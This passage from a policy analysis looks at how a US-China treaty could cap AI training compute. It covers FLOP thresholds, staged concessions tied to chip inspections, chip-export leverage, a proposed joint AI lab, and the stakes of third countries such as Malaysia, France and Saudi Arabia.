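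(2 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about twelve times the largest known training run. The United States could not take the chips back if China later broke the treaty, so delivering them in instalments, each after a successful inspection, would be safer. Renting out computing time would be safer still because the owner can cut it off, but this would also make it less valuable to China.

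The United States has already given away some of its leverage from chip exports. When Trump allowed more chip sales in December 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that he did not seem to have received anything in return and described China as determined to build its own supply chain. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s. Chip access may therefore win fewer concessions than American negotiators expect. However, new controls that month on Chinese firms' use of rented American chips abroad give the negotiators something more to trade. China could offer steadier rare earth exports, which remained in dispute after the Shenzhen meeting.

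Sharing the benefits of AI would reduce what a state loses by lagging behind. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. If both had equal access to its models, a cap on everyone else's training would not affect which of them was ahead. But the two governments would have to share chips and secrets that they now work hard to keep from each other. The Center for American Progress suggests that both sides take the smaller step of publishing their research on aligning and controlling AI, arguing that this research gives neither a lasting competitive advantage.

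Staged thresholds would let each side make concessions as the other did. In the model, the treaty could begin with a prohibition at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a licensing threshold at 10^25. A would give up most of its lead in models but stay ahead, and B would admit inspectors. Once B had registered its chips and accounted for smuggled ones, the prohibition could fall to 2 × 10^26, which would give the two states parity. If B stopped cooperating, the limit would stay where it was. The weakness is that B would gain most from the first stage, so A would probably want the chip inspections to begin before its own limit took effect.

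The United States could agree to equal seats on the body that revises the threshold without giving up any chips, and equal seats would matter to a government that resents second place. China could accept a larger American stock of compute more easily if it had an equal say over future limits. However, equal vetoes would favor whichever state benefited from the existing rule. For example, a state that benefited from an existing FLOP limit could block a change to a capability trigger.

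### States outside the two powers

Other countries also affect the ratio of US to Chinese compute. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) describes giant data centres in Malaysia as a key source of NVIDIA compute for leading Chinese companies. The November controls require licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries. A treaty with national limits on compute would have to specify which country's total these chips count towards, and Malaysia would want a say in that decision. If they counted towards the host country's total, China could expand by renting abroad, whereas counting them towards the user's country would require inspectors to have customer records as well as a count of chips.

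France and Saudi Arabia each have a developer with an identified model above 10^25 FLOP. A treaty that banned models above that level but exempted existing ones would leave both countries permanently behind two powers whose exempt models were much larger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear energy. Countries without frontier developers could ask for something comparable, such as guaranteed access to the exempt models at a fixed price.

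China already offers many poorer states free models, and openness was a main theme of Xi's speech launching the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in 2026. A treaty that stopped developers from publishing their most capable models would take away the benefit of these free models. Poorer states might therefore side with China on open models, even if they agreed with the United States on where to set the threshold.
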